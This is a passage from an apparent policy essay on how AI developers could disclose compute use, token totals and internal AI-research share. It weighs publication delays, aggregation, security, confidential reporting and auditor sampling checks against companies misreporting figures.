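The split within R&D is more sensitive. Chan and colleagues note that it reveals how a company's resources compare with its competitors' and how productive its research is. A rival that saw a developer triple its spending on generating training data might do the same.

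Publishing data after a delay is the natural way to protect companies' strategic information, which loses value quickly, but the data also quickly becomes less useful to the public. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, its current total is 41% above a three-month-old figure, twice a six-month-old one and four times a year-old one. With a year's delay, researchers could still test their methods and study long-term trends, but the data would be nearly useless for predicting a shortage.

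Companies have less reason to keep broad totals secret. Rivals already estimate them, as OpenAI did for Anthropic's power capacity, and MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic already disclose some of them to investors in filings.

A government or research institute could collect reports from the leading developers and publish only the sum, which would hide individual companies' figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems and potentially publish industry-wide totals.

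Aggregation protects companies less than it seems to when there are so few of them. If only two took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Aggregation can also hide the changes that matter most. If five developers of equal size each use 10% of their compute internally and one raises its share to 30%, the combined share rises only to 14%, and nobody outside the system can tell which company changed. Readers also can't interpret a total, such as China's national token count, unless they know which companies reported and what each one counted.

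### Security and privacy

Details about individual data centers could help someone attack them or steal a model, so the specimen report gives company-wide totals and no locations. It also contains nothing about individual customers or what they wrote.

Wan and colleagues give some evidence that companies can disclose general information without compromising security. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason to withhold other information, but both published enough about how they prevent model theft to satisfy the index.

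**Confidential reports** are better suited to data about individual sites or the compute used for dangerous-capability tests. The government can use them to plan electricity supply or decide when to investigate, but the public learns almost nothing. Outside researchers can't check the data for mistakes, and an agency without enough technical staff may miss them. Confidential reporting works better if the agency has to publish a summary.

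### Figures that companies could manipulate

Companies have a reason to influence the numbers they report once those numbers have consequences. Chan and colleagues warn that developers might understate AI's share of their research for fear of government intervention. For instance, a developer could label its research agents' work as product testing, or count an experiment as service to customers because a few customers tried the resulting model.

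**Outside auditors** could make this much harder:

1. They compare the compute total with chip inventories, cloud bills and electricity records, to check that no large group of chips is missing.
2. They compare the token total with billing records and server logs.
3. They draw 400 H100e-hours at random from the logs and sort them into categories themselves. This estimates each category's share to within about five percentage points, at 95% confidence.

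The third check should sample computing time instead of jobs, because one large training run can use more compute than thousands of small experiments. A margin of error of five percentage points is small enough to catch a developer that reports 10% internal use when the actual figure is 30%, but not one that underreports it by two points. Halving the error requires a sample four times as large.

Audits cost money and take time, and the auditor has to understand the developer's systems. They also add little to public knowledge if the auditor can't publish much beyond its conclusions, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic. An auditor should at least be able to publish the size of any errors and object publicly if a company changes its definitions.

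Accurately reported figures can also mislead, for example after a change of tokenizer. Common definitions would help, and the Commission's power to set measurement methods shows how a regulator might impose them. But fixed categories go out of date. A form from 2023, for example, would probably have had no line for hidden reasoning. Regulators would therefore need to update the categories and ask for figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one period.

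Developers could publish user counts and token totals after three months with little risk, since they already announce similar numbers when it suits them. After six months, they could publish the split of compute between R&D and serving customers, as a range. I'd leave the finer breakdown of R&D, including internal use for AI research, to confidential reports checked by an auditor, because that data is the most sensitive and the easiest to manipulate. The public would then depend on the auditor for evidence of AI-driven research, so the auditor should at least publish whether the share of compute going to internal use is rising, and roughly how fast.
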